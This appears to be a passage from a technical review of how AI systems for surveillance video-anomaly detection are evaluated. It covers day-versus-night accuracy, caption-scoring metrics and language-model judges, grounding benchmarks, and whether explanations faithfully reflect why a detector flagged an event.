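The last row applies the daytime success rates to the 13 near-misses and six collisions in the night sample. This turns a 26-point advantage for daytime into a six-point advantage for night. Zhang and colleagues recommend the overall figures as the fair comparison because the night samples for each kind of event are so small. That is a good reason to distrust the night success rates of 15% and 100%, but it doesn't make the overall figures fairer, since they mostly reflect how many collisions each group contains.

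Even without that problem, 19 scenes would tell us little. Suppose one daytime draw had 13 correct answers out of 19, or 68%. The standard error of the difference between two independent shares, p₁ and p₂, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scenes. Here it comes to 0.156, or about 16 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gap of 26 points could plausibly be anything from −4 to 57. Drawing the daytime scenes 200 times makes the daytime figure steadier. If we treat it as coming from all 126 scenes, the interval is still from about 2 to 50 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 19 night scenes.

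Zhang and colleagues drew coloured outlines around pedestrians and cars to help the model. The outlines raised daytime accuracy from 68% to 71% but lowered night accuracy from 42% to 37%. The researchers suggest that night accuracy fell because outlines add clutter to a noisy picture. The same caution applies to this finding, because the system got only one fewer night scene right, seven instead of eight.

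All 19 scenes contained a near-miss or a collision, so the comparison also can't show whether the system raises more false alarms on ordinary traffic at night.

### Wolves that are easier to find in the dark

Dede and Förster placed their camera in wolf enclosures at two German wildlife parks and ran a YOLO object detector they had trained to find wolves. People had marked every wolf they could see in the test images.

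| | Images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 806 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Night, infrared | 334 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The detector looks much better at night because the night test leaves out distant wolves. By day, people mark distant wolves with the help of neighbouring images in the series, and the detector misses many of them. At night, the infrared lamp lights only the nearest 15 metres, so people can't see distant wolves to mark them. At night, the camera also records only when something moves within range of the lamp.

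In a made-up example, 100 wolves stand within 15 metres of the camera and 100 stand farther away. By day the detector finds 70 of the near wolves and 30 of the far ones, for a recall of 50%. At night it finds 65 of the near wolves and none of the far ones. If annotators label only the near wolves at night, the measured recall is 65%, but recall over all 200 wolves is 33%.

A farmer worried about livestock needs the 33% figure, because wolves beyond the lamp's range still threaten the animals. The same problem can affect any surveillance dataset labelled by people who watched only the night footage. If annotators can't see a theft in a dark corner, they label the clip normal, and a detector that misses the theft is scored as correct.

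### Filming the same scene twice

*EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pairs day and night videos to remove differences in events. The footage is first-person video from a moving camera, not surveillance video, but the design is useful. The researchers rendered 50 pairs in simulated indoor scenes, changing only the lighting. For another 20 pairs, a person walked through real places in Sofia by day, then repeated the walk at night while watching the daytime video on a phone to match the route and the actions.

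The researchers then asked ten vision-language models the same questions about both versions, such as what stands next to the sink. On average, accuracy fell by 32.8% on the simulated pairs and 25.0% on the real ones. It is unclear from the main text whether these are percentage points or shares of the daytime score. The difference is large, because even the best model answered only about 31% of all the night questions correctly. Accuracy fell more at night for recognising objects and reading text than for navigation and counting, which were already difficult by day.

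The answers to the paired questions came mainly from the daytime videos, and people then checked them. This avoids the problem with the wolves, because an object stays in the test after dark. It can also be too strict, since some questions may ask about details that nobody could see at night. Yee and colleagues instead did not count people who were too poorly lit to see. An operator needs both figures, because better software may detect an event that people can see in the footage, but an event hidden by darkness requires a lamp or another camera.

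Zhang and colleagues used the image model DINOv2 to pick, from ten daytime clips, the one that showed the same place as a given clip. It was right for 45.7% of daytime clips and 28.7% of night clips in the simulated videos, and for 84.5% and 74.5% in the real ones. A detector that compares new frames with stored normal ones, like Rashidi's in the previous section, would therefore probably flag ordinary night footage as unusual if it had stored only daytime frames. Recording a few ordinary nights as well should reduce the problem with little extra work.

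### Brightening the picture

One remedy is to improve the image before the model receives it. The night-vision processing in SynDORBench amplifies the dark image, corrects its colours, removes noise and raises the contrast within small areas. It raised average night accuracy for 17 of the 18 models. GPT-4o mini regained 12 of the 25 points it had lost.

The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model behind several anomaly-detection results in earlier sections. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 74.7%, so operators should check how enhancement affects the model they use.

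These gains come from still images. Zhang, Doughty and Snoek warn that enhancing video can harm activity recognition by distorting colours and introducing sudden changes between frames. An anomaly detector could flag a sudden change in brightness as an event. Enhancement also takes computing time, and it can't restore a figure that left no signal in the recording.

Training on dark footage is another option. Zhang, Doughty and Snoek trained activity recognisers using unlabelled dark videos that didn't need to show the activities of interest, and added sound, which doesn't depend on light. They report better results in the dark than with enhancement, but many security cameras record no sound. In *EgoNight*, tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on simulated night scenes raised its accuracy on real night videos from 14.8% to 20.6%.

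### How to measure the gap properly

A sound test would use fixed cameras and compare day with night at the same places. It could work as follows.

1. Actors perform the same events at the same spots by day and by night, at several distances. The script supplies the labels, so an event counts even if the camera barely recorded it. Separate viewers note which events a person can see in the footage.
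2. Each camera also records many hours of ordinary activity in both conditions. A hundred hours with one false alarm an hour would give about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, or less precisely if the alarms come in bursts.
3. Researchers choose a threshold for each condition on separate footage, so that the system raises the same number of false alarms per hour by day and by night. They then compare recall.
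4. They also report what happens if the daytime threshold stays in place at night, as it would in a system that nobody adjusts.

The last two steps can give very different results. Suppose a detector catches 70% of events by day with one false alarm an hour. With the same threshold at night, it still catches 70%, but headlights and insects near the lamp set off six false alarms an hour. When the operator raises the threshold to get back to one an hour, recall drops to 40%. Someone who measured only recall at the daytime threshold would conclude that darkness makes no difference. A system that returns only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust, so this comparison would require a score based on its probabilities.

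Pairing also reduces the number of scenes needed. Suppose researchers film 200 scenes both by day and at night, and the system detects the event in 150 by day and 120 at night, a gap of 15 points. If it succeeds only by day in 40 scenes and only at night in 10, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way. With a different set of 200 scenes for each condition, it would be about 9 points. Without pairing, researchers would need about 700 scenes by day and 700 at night to measure a gap like the one in the traffic study to within 5 points.

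Results should also be reported separately for each type of camera. A colour camera under street lamps, an infrared camera with a short-range lamp and a thermal camera, which records heat, fail in different ways, so an average over the three would not accurately describe any of them.

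## How are written explanations of flagged events scored?

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. Suppose a man in a red jacket snatches a woman's bag on a station forecourt, and a system reports that a woman in a red jacket snatched a man's bag. The report has high plausibility (how convincing it is to a reader) but low correctness (whether it matches the video). A guard relying on it might stop the victim. Most scoring methods compare an explanation with a reference description of the video, and many would miss this error or barely penalise it.

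### Counting shared words

The oldest methods count the words that an explanation shares with the reference. Researchers borrowed them from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning.

BLEU measures how many of the explanation's phrases also appear in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of matching phrases of one to four words, then

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

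The penalty lowers the score of any explanation shorter than the reference.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the generated explanation and the reference, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the generated explanation gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The score combines the two as in F1.

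METEOR matches single words, including word stems and synonyms. In its original form,

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³),

where P and R are the matched shares of the explanation and the reference, and a chunk is an unbroken run of matched words. Recall counts much more than precision, and scattered matches lower the score.

CIDEr compares the phrases in a model's explanation with those in the reference, giving more weight to phrases that are rare across the test set's references. "Grabs the bag" therefore counts for more than "in the".

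A reference explanation might be "the man in the red jacket grabs the bag from the woman and runs away". One system writes "the woman in the red jacket grabs the bag from the man and runs away", and another writes "a man steals a bag from a woman". The scores below count only exact word matches.

| Metric | Fluent, wrong attacker | Short, correct |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.35 |
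| METEOR | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The first sentence uses exactly the same words as the reference, and 12 of its 14 word pairs match. The second shares only four words and no three-word phrase with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. CIDEr can't be computed for a single video, but its single-word part would give the first sentence a perfect score whatever the weights. Several references per video would help the second sentence, because one of them might use "steals", but they would not lower the first sentence's score.

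### Asking a language model to judge

Many newer benchmarks use a language model to score the explanation against the reference, following a rubric. The model can recognise that "steals" and "grabs" may describe the same act, but it usually receives only text, so it can't check the explanation or the reference against the video.

Some rubrics mix plausibility with correctness. According to *FineVAU*, the VAU-Eval judging method scores the type of event, key concepts, fluency, informativeness and factual consistency. If those five criteria count equally, a fluent and detailed account of the wrong event could earn two fifths of the points, for fluency and informativeness.

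*Who Did What to Whom and Where Is It Grounded?* (Song, Chon and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rubric. The judge, gpt-6-luna, gives a single score from 0 to 1 for whether two captions describe the same abnormal event, and is told to ignore differences in wording. A score of 0.7 to 0.9 means minor differences, 0.4 to 0.6 means key aspects are missing, and 0.1 to 0.3 means major discrepancies. Even with this rubric, it's unclear how to score a caption that gets the event and the people right but swaps the attacker and the victim. A judge could justify either 0.5 or 0.2.

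Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers written in the style of their own model family. When they compare two answers, the order can affect which one they choose. In surveillance, a judge that favours length could give a higher score to a report padded with invented details.

Repeating the judgment doesn't remove such biases. When Song and colleagues ran their judge three times, each system's average score for its captions of the event varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.36 points out of 100. But a second judge, Mistral Small 3.2, scored all eight systems higher, by 0.8 to 10.1 points, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

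The ranking of the systems was more consistent. The two judges disagreed only about which system was worst, and METEOR ranked all eight as Mistral did. Counting words can evidently separate systems of very different quality, even though it performs badly on single sentences. All three rankings come from automatic scores, so their agreement doesn't prove that people would rank the systems the same way.

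### Checking what, who and where

*FineVAU* replaces the overall grade with a checklist. Its metric, FV-Score, works in four steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a video and human-written captions of it. It splits the captions into single events, adds events that they left out, and lists the people and objects involved, their visible features and the setting.
2. The vision-language model under test writes a free report on the video.
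3. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks the report for each item on the list. An event ("what") scores 1 if the report describes it accurately, 0.5 if partly and 0 if the event is missing or wrong. Each item about the participants ("who") or the setting ("where") scores 0 or 1.
4. The three totals are combined with weights:

FV-Score = what + 2 × who + where.

The result shows which kind of information a report lacks. Across five open vision-language models, the average score was 61% for the setting, 40% for the people and objects, 19% for the features of those people and objects, and 12% for events.

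The overall score can hide how few of the events a model describes. Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly higher overall than LLaVA-OneVision (32.9 against 32.2) because it described the setting better, but it described fewer of the events (9.1% against 13.0%). An operator would probably prefer LLaVA-OneVision's reports.

About three quarters of the 17,813 events on the lists are normal, so a report that described every crime perfectly and left out everything else would get an event score of only about 25%. Partial credit can also be generous. In an example from *FineVAU*, a report of two people in a heated discussion earns half a point when the reference has two men fighting, though in a control room that would be a missed assault.

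The checklist covers only what the reference contains, so mentioning a knife that wasn't there doesn't change a report's score. FV-Score in effect measures recall, and a longer report has more chances to match items on the list.

To test whether the metric agrees with people, the developers asked eight specialists to rank reports on 60 UCF-Crime videos, with three specialists per video. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote three reports for each video, of which one was complete, one left out some key details and one failed to describe the anomaly. The table gives each metric's correlation with the human rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

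| Metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| CIDEr | −0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.19 |
| AnomEVAL (language-model judge) | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 |
| FV-Score, equal weights | 0.51 |
| VAU-Eval (language-model judge) | 0.53 |
| FV-Score, double weight on "who" | 0.61 |

FV-Score's developers tried four sets of weights. The metric ranks first with double weight on "who" (0.61) or "what" (0.56), falls just below VAU-Eval with equal weights, and drops to 0.47 with double weight on "where". The developers chose the double weight for "who" using the same human rankings, so FV-Score and VAU-Eval are best treated as about level until someone tests the chosen weights on new videos. AnomEVAL did worse than ROUGE-L, so a language-model judge isn't always better than counting words.

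CIDEr's negative correlation with the specialists' judgments is so strong that reversing its ranking would match them slightly better than FV-Score does. A simple property such as length may separate the good reports from the bad ones. A comparison with a plain word count would help to settle this.

The study also provides little evidence about false explanations. The weaker reports were weak because they left out information, so a metric could do well without ever detecting that a report misidentified the attacker. The specialists agreed with one another only 68% of the time, a figure that isn't corrected for chance.

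### Tying each phrase to a place in the picture

Song and colleagues' benchmark, AnomGround, tests whether a phrase like "the man in the red jacket" picks out the right person. It has 412 clips from six datasets, including UCF-Crime, ShanghaiTech and MSAD. Seven annotators marked 763 participants as either acting in the event or affected by it. SAM 2, a model that follows an object's outline through a video, drew their outlines, and the annotators checked every frame.

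1. The vision-language model receives up to eight frames and writes one sentence about the event, marking the phrase for whoever acts and the phrase for whoever is affected.
2. The model draws a box around each of them, and SAM 2 turns the boxes into outlines through the clip.
3. The scoring measures the overlap between predicted and true regions (shared area divided by total area) and averages it over frames. It uses the lower of the overlaps for the acting and affected groups.
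4. If that overlap reaches a threshold, the clip keeps the judge's caption score. Otherwise it scores zero.

The grounding-conditioned caption score (GCC) is the average score over all clips. If a clip's caption scores 0.9 and its regions overlap the robber by 0.6 and the victim by 0.05, the clip scores 0 at a threshold of 0.1 because the overlap with the victim is too low.

GCC accepts the two regions in either order, so it would still not penalize the swapped attacker. A role-aware version, rGCC, requires the region that the model labels as acting to match the person who acted, and every member of a group to pass the threshold separately. A strict version also gives zero if the model names a victim in an event that has none.

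The table shows five of the eight systems. The first four pair a general vision-language model with SAM 2, while Veason-R1 was trained to locate things in video. All scores are out of 100.

| System | Caption score | GCC, threshold 0.1 | GCC, average of thresholds 0.1–0.9 | rGCC, threshold 0.1 | Strict rGCC, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.5 | 33.2 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 |
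| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.0 | 33.7 | 20.9 | 24.2 | 12.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.9 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37.3 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Veason-R1-3B | 25.2 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 6.3 |

Song and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.5 writes better captions but Qwen3-VL has the higher GCC. The GCC gap is only half a point at a threshold of 0.1, and Qwen3.5 has the higher rGCC at the same threshold. The published margins of error cover only the variation between runs of the judge, and the choice of 412 clips adds more uncertainty.

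Veason-R1's caption score is almost 16 points below InternVL3's, but its GCC averaged over thresholds is higher. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL both scored 24.9 for describing what participants look like, but their GCC on that task was 11.0 and 19.3 respectively, so they look equally good if you compare only the text scores.

Groups cause further errors. On clips where several people or objects share a role, Qwen3-VL located the groups as a whole in 58.6% of cases but every individual in only 15.7%. If three people attack a man, the model can pass the group check by locating only the two largest attackers.

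A separate experiment comes closest to measuring how often models confuse attackers and victims. Song and colleagues outlined and numbered the participants in clips where some acted and others were affected, then asked four models which were which. InternVL3-8B labelled 47% of the affected participants as acting, and Qwen3.5-9B did so for 19%. Qwen3.5 did best overall, but it gave every participant the right role in only 49% of clips. Some affected participants are objects, such as a stolen bag, so not all of these errors mistake a victim for an attacker. Still, the models often confused the roles even though the participants were already marked.

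All eight systems also located the affected group (the victims) less accurately than the acting group, with lower overlap. Size seems to explain much of this for Qwen3-VL. In 68% of clips with both roles, the affected group took up less of the picture than the acting group, and Qwen3-VL's overlap was 32 out of 100 for the affected group and 60 for the acting group. In the other clips, its overlap was higher for the affected group (50 against 44).

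AnomGround's clips contain only the abnormal part of each video, so it doesn't test whether a model invents incidents in normal footage. The systems that use SAM 2 draw their boxes after writing the sentence, with the sentence as context. A match therefore shows that the model can find what it described, but not that the description is faithful, meaning that it reflects what triggered the alarm.

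### Right alarm, wrong reason

A model can score well on average for both detection and explanation even if the videos it classifies correctly are not the ones it explains well. Yang and colleagues therefore score whether each decision and its reasoning are right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. They tested AnomalyRuler, their system that derives rules from normal footage, on 100 ShanghaiTech frames, half of them abnormal. For each frame, the language model chose between "normal" and three answers that each cited a rule for anomalies. Only one of the three rules fitted each abnormal frame.

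| System | Both right | Only the decision right | Only the reasoning right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked directly | 57% | 4% | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-4V with an anomaly-detection prompt | 74% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| AnomalyRuler | 83% | 1% | 15% | 1% |

(The printed definition of the third outcome repeats that of the second, but the results make sense only if it means a wrong decision with right reasoning.)

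"Right reasoning" here means only that the conclusion follows from the written description of the frame, even if that description is false. When Yang and colleagues corrected the descriptions by hand, the third column dropped to zero for every system, and AnomalyRuler got 99% of the frames fully right. Its reasoning in the original run had therefore followed correctly from false descriptions. If a description includes a cyclist who isn't there, the conclusion "cycling breaks the rules" counts as right reasoning, but the operator receives a false explanation.

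Correct alarms for the wrong reason, shown in the second column, should worry operators most because the outcome doesn't reveal the error. They are rare in this test, perhaps because the wrong rules were easy to reject. Yang and colleagues picked the wrong rules at random, so the alternatives for a frame with a cyclist were "climbing on a tree" and a vehicle blocking a crossing. A harder test would offer rules that nearly fit, such as running or skateboarding.

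The test is also small, and all the rules to choose from came from AnomalyRuler itself. AnomalyRuler's nine-point lead over GPT-4V has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, so the counting method is more useful than the ranking.

### What the larger benchmarks find

Models do worst on questions about why an incident happened and what it led to. *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tests eight open vision-language models of up to seven billion parameters, using 589,380 question-and-answer pairs built from 3,030 surveillance videos. A language model, GLM-4-Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 5 on factual accuracy, detail, fit with the overall story and the order of events. The best model averaged 3.02, but no model scored above 1.96 on questions about an anomaly's cause or above 1.81 on questions about its result.

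Every clip in this benchmark has 18 general questions, and the 3,586 abnormal clips each have six more about the anomaly itself. These 21,516 anomaly questions make up 3.7% of the total. The questions about whether an anomaly is present cover only abnormal clips, which favors models that tend to answer "yes". That may be why the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored higher on them (2.94) than any other model, including those with seven billion.

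Fine-tuning slightly raised the average score of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, from 2.60 to 2.74, but lowered its score for detecting anomalies from 1.85 to 1.58. The overall gain may be overstated, because Liu and colleagues divided training and test data by clip, so the model may have trained on other parts of the test videos.

For *VALU*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to write the reference descriptions. Five annotators described 750 abnormal videos at five levels: the whole event, the visibly abnormal segment, the action, its consequence and how others responded. They also marked the times to a tenth of a second. These annotations address a problem with older labels, which often stop when the attack does. When He and colleagues asked two models which of two segments contained the anomaly, both tended to choose the unlabelled aftermath, such as a robbed man lying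 on the ground. He and colleagues also blurred on-screen text that might give the answer away.

In one task, models describe the anomaly in their own words. The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracts these descriptions, and both they and the references are split into single facts. Answers are then scored on coverage (how much of the reference they include) and consistency (how correctly they do so). For whole events, the highest scores among 18 model set-ups were 21% for coverage and 36% for consistency.

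Describing an event and saying when it happened turned out to be separate skills. InternVL3 with 78 billion parameters had the best consistency for whole events, but the times it gave overlapped the true ones by only 2%. VideoLLaMA3-7B had an overlap of 80% and a consistency of 30%. Its high overlap may partly reflect events that fill most of a video, since whole events include the build-up and the aftermath.

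VALU's multiple-choice task tests whether a model will accept a plausible but false description of a video. In the first version, one of five descriptions is correct. The second version removes the correct description, so the right answer is that something abnormal happens but none of the descriptions fits. The third pairs normal videos with descriptions of invented incidents, so the right answer is "no anomaly". Random guessing would be right 14% of the time in the first version and 17% in the other two. The table gives accuracy for whole events.

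| Model | Finds the right description | Rejects false descriptions of an abnormal video | Rejects invented incidents in a normal video |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 72% | 20% | 96% |
| InternVL3-9B | 65% | 52% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62% | 40% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36% | 76% | 98% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 14% | 91% | 57% |
| Holmes-VAU-2B | 43% | 0% | 0% |

InternVL3-78B looks strongest when the right description is among the options, but does little better than chance when it isn't. MiMo-VL shows the opposite pattern and seems to choose "none of these" for almost every abnormal video. As with the yes/no questions in earlier sections, a model can score well in either column alone by leaning towards one answer. InternVL3-9B has the highest average across the first two columns, at 58%.

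Holmes-VAU, a model tuned to explain anomalies, never rejected an invented incident in a normal video. It also never rejected false descriptions of abnormal videos, so it may be unable to choose an option that rejects a description at all. He and colleagues suggest that models tuned this way fit their training tasks too closely. An operator risks having a system that always explains an incident, even when nothing happened. All of these results come from open models, and He and colleagues have yet to test stronger models such as GPT-5.4.

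In *VAGU & GtS*, Gao, Yang and colleagues cover more videos (3,520 abnormal and 4,047 normal, in 21 categories). They also added more than 20,000 questions with fixed answers, which can be scored without a judge. They report that captions from current models usually name the right people and objects but often mistake anomalies for normal behaviour. This matches FineVAU's finding that models do better on "who" than on "what".

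Gao and colleagues also propose JeAUG, a single score that combines the accuracy of the description with the accuracy of the timing, using video length as a weight. A combined score makes it easy to rank systems, but the two parts are worth publishing too. In VALU's results, InternVL3-78B and VideoLLaMA3-7B fail in opposite ways, and an operator would need to know which failure to expect.

### When a model writes the reference

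Writing thousands of detailed references by hand is expensive, so most of these benchmarks rely on models for part of the work.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the references | What scores free-text answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineVAU | People, then expanded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| AnomGround | Gemini 3 Flash, corrected by people | gpt-6-luna |
| SurveillanceVQA-589K | People and LLaVA-Video-7B, merged and turned into questions by Qwen models | GLM-4-Flash |
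| VALU | People | DeepSeek-V3 extracts the descriptions |
| VAGU | People supplied key phrases, models wrote and expanded the text, people checked it | JeAUG |

When a model adds facts to a reference explanation, they count as correct, including any mistakes that the checkers miss. This gives an advantage to that model and similar ones. For example, a reference might contain ten facts, six written by people and four added by model A, one of which is false. Models A and B each report three of the human-written facts. Model A also repeats its four additions and scores 7 out of 10, while model B reports two of the three true additions and scores 5. On the human-written facts alone, both score 3 out of 6.

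In SurveillanceVQA-589K, LLaVA-Video-7B helped write the reference answers and also came first in the test, scoring 3.02. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses the same family of language model, Qwen2, came second with 3.00. A lead of 0.02 means little, and LLaVA-Video may simply be a good model. Every clip has human captions, so scoring the same answers against those captions alone would show whether the order changes.

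FineVAU has a similar overlap because it used Gemini models to expand the references, write the reports for the human study and do the judging. The comparison with human rankings makes this less of a problem, because the specialists' opinions didn't come from Gemini. But the study covers only reports by Gemini, so it can't show whether the metric is equally fair to models that describe events in a different style.

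How much human checking reduces these problems depends on how much time the checkers have. Gao and colleagues report that 20 annotators took about 650 hours to build VAGU. If that is the combined total, they spent about five minutes per video on filtering, describing, timing and checking, with at least three people working on each video at every stage. That is enough time to catch a description of the wrong event, but a wrong detail in a long, fluent paragraph would be much easier to miss.

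## Does the explanation reflect why the model flagged the event?

Suppose a system gives the bag snatch on the station forecourt a score of 0.94 and writes "a man in a red jacket snatches a woman's bag". An evaluator then edits both people out of the clip, and the empty forecourt still scores 0.90. The theft had almost no effect on the score, so the explanation describes the clip correctly but is unfaithful to why the model flagged it.

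An explanation can also be faithful to the model's reason for flagging an event but wrong about the video. For example, a model might mistake a hug for a struggle, raise the anomaly score because of that mistake, and write "a man attacks a woman".

A guard who has to act now needs a correct explanation, but someone trying to predict the next alarm needs one that is faithful to the model's reasons for flagging the event. Suppose a manager reads fifty correct reports of thefts on a forecourt and concludes that the system recognises theft, when it actually recognises forecourts and will flag quiet evenings there too. In practice, VadCLIP flagged 44% of the harmless generated videos set at the scenes of crimes in its training data.

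Researchers use "faithful" both for explanations that match what is shown and for explanations that reflect why the model gave its answer. In *Journey Before Destination* (2025), Uppaal, Htut and colleagues split a model's reasoning about still images into perception and reasoning steps, and use other vision-language models to judge whether each perception step matches the image. They call this visual faithfulness, but in this report's terms it is correctness, because a step can match the image without influencing the answer.

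### How the text and the score are connected

In many systems, one component computes the anomaly score and another writes a caption. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) argues that such captions are after-the-fact rationalisations because they aren't used to compute the score. The caption and the score may still agree, since both depend on the same video, but the design doesn't ensure it.

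Huang and colleagues had a separate scoring head give the verdict while Qwen3.5-9B independently wrote the explanation. Two language-model judges found that the explanation supported the verdict for only 43% to 44% of clips, compared with 78% to 79% when Qwen gave both. Some explanations may have just described the scene without supporting either verdict.

Other systems compute the score from the text, as LAVAD does with its captions. The text then affects the score by construction, though not always in the way a reader would assume. LATERN, the system by Piehl and Ye, combines the model's yes/no verdict on a segment with a count of keywords in its explanation:

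score = α × verdict + γ × (anomaly words) − δ × (words denying an anomaly).

Suppose a "yes" scores 0.6, and the words "attacks" and "steals" are on the list and add 0.1 each. A "yes" with the text "a man attacks a woman and steals her bag" then scores 0.8. A "yes" with the text "a man takes a woman's bag by force" describes the same event in different words, but scores 0.6 if none of those words are on the list. LATERN later writes a new explanation for each suspicious stretch of video, so the operator doesn't read the text used for the keyword count.

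A model can also produce the verdict and the explanation in a single generation, in which case their order matters. Huang and colleagues prompt the model to write "Normal" or "Abnormal" on the first line and the visual evidence after it. Because the score comes from the first word, the explanation can't have contributed to it. The verdict is part of the input while the model writes the explanation, so the model may justify whichever verdict it gave.

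A model that reasons before giving its verdict may reach a different one, because the reasoning can affect the decision. Domingos and colleagues concluded that open-ended reasoning can strengthen a model's bias towards judging surveillance footage normal, although their detection scores, discussed earlier, didn't support this. If a system raises an alarm without being asked to reason, and someone later asks it to reason about that alarm, its reasons may explain a new decision rather than the original one.

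### Asking what would happen without the robber

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tested Holmes-VAU, the vision-language model tuned to explain anomalies, by giving it the same video with two different prompts. One was its default prompt, and the other was a counterfactual prompt asking which anomalies would occur without a named element of the scene. They then compared the explanations and the scores.

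They did this on three videos, all from the demonstration files that Holmes-VAU's developers published.

| Video | Explanation under the counterfactual prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Changes, but still mentions the person the prompt excluded | Nearly identical |
| Earthquake | Changes from a car accident to a normal street scene | Below 0.2 throughout, with both prompts |
| Strong wind | Still names a tornado, though the prompt excluded the wind | Nearly identical |

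The explanation changed in two of the three videos, while the score barely changed in any of them. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on the explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, because the video never changed. A score for the robbery should stay high when someone asks a hypothetical question about it.

The earthquake video is stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on the counterfactual prompt. With the default prompt, Holmes-VAU described "a sudden and unexpected occurrence of a car accident" while its score stayed below 0.2, so an operator would have received a report of an accident that the score didn't reflect. Three demonstration videos are too few to show how often this happens.

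### Auditing a detector by changing its input

To find out what a score depends on, an evaluator has to change the detector's input. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev do this with ETU (Explain The Unexplainable), a method for detectors that take video features as input. These features are lists of numbers that a pretrained encoder such as CLIP produces for each short piece of video. ETU leaves the detectors' weights unchanged.

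1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, watches each video at one frame per second and writes a graph of what happens. It lists the agents, then their actions, then the outcomes, with links between them. For the forecourt, the graph might run from "person" to "pulls bag" to "bag changes hands". The prompt forbids words like "robbery".
2. A smaller network learns to predict this graph from the video features alone and to compress it into 512 numbers. At test time, the audit no longer needs the vision-language model.
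3. The audit masks part of the predicted graph. It can remove the outcome chains (every outcome and whatever leads to it), remove the background nodes that lead to no outcome, or replace the contents with wrong ones.
4. A diffusion model regenerates the video features. It adds noise to the real features and then removes the noise step by step, guided by either the full graph or the masked one.
5. The frozen detector scores both versions, and the audit compares the results over the whole test set:

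change = AUC with the full graph − AUC with the masked graph.

If the detector relies on what the mask removed, its AUC should fall. The table gives the loss in AUC points for six detectors on UCF-Crime with CLIP features. The first column compares the real features with those regenerated from the full graph, and the other columns compare regenerated features with each other.

| Detector | Regeneration alone | Outcome chains removed | As many random nodes removed | Contents replaced |
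|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 0.09 | 6.78 | −1.45 | 37.49 |
| UR-DMU | 0.13 | 5.21 | −0.68 | 4.03 |
| RTFM | −0.10 | 6.77 | 0.86 | 16.48 |
| DSANet | 0.16 | 4.23 | −1.22 | 37.52 |
| VadCLIP | 0.03 | 6.47 | 1.13 | 22.58 |
| GlanceVAD | 0.30 | 5.09 | 0.37 | 31.75 |

Removing the outcome chains lowered every detector's AUC by 4.23 to 6.78 points, while removing the same number of random nodes changed it by −1.45 to 1.13 points. Removing the outcome chains lowered AUC more for all six detectors, and each 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, although VadCLIP's lower bound is only 0.47. The intervals account for variation in the choice of videos, but not in which random nodes the audit drew.

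Replacing the contents had a larger effect on five of the six detectors. DSANet's AUC fell from about 89% to 52%, close to chance, while UR-DMU's fell by only four points. These larger losses are harder to interpret because D'Amicantonio and Bondarev controlled for the size of the change only on the outcome chains.

### Is the drop caused by the missing content?

Deletion tests can mislead because an input with a piece missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. An earlier method, ROAR, addresses this by retraining the model on the damaged inputs. Another, ROAD, fills the gap with plausible values, because a model may be able to infer the right answer from the shape of the gap.

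ETU regenerates the input instead. Regenerating it from the full graph lowered the six detectors' scores by at most 0.30 points, so they barely react to the process itself. The random deletions are the better check on the masked versions. They moved the features about as far as removing the outcome chains did, but the average score rose by 0.17 points after the random deletions and fell by 5.76 after the chains were removed. A detector that reacted only to odd-looking features should have scored lower in both cases.

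The audit still depends on how D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the network that reads the graph. Their training objective makes removing the outcome chains change the 512 numbers sharply for an abnormal video but only a little for a normal one. Without this objective, removing the chains lowered performance by 0.23 to 2.22 points and removing random nodes lowered it by 0.30 to 1.00, with no reliable difference between the two.

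Because this training used the labels "normal" and "abnormal", the mask may remove a general signal of abnormality as well as the particular people and actions in the graph. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev interpret the result as dependence on content that the graph controls, and don't claim that the audit deletes a concept. Removing background nodes had almost no effect (between −0.03 and 0.00 points), but this also follows from the training, so it doesn't show that detectors ignore the background.

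They did keep this kind of objective out of the diffusion model. When they trained a version to make the masked features differ, the detectors lost 9.6 to 42.5 points from random deletions, often more than from removing the outcome chains. An audit tool trained to produce a contrast can therefore find one whether or not the detector relies on the content.

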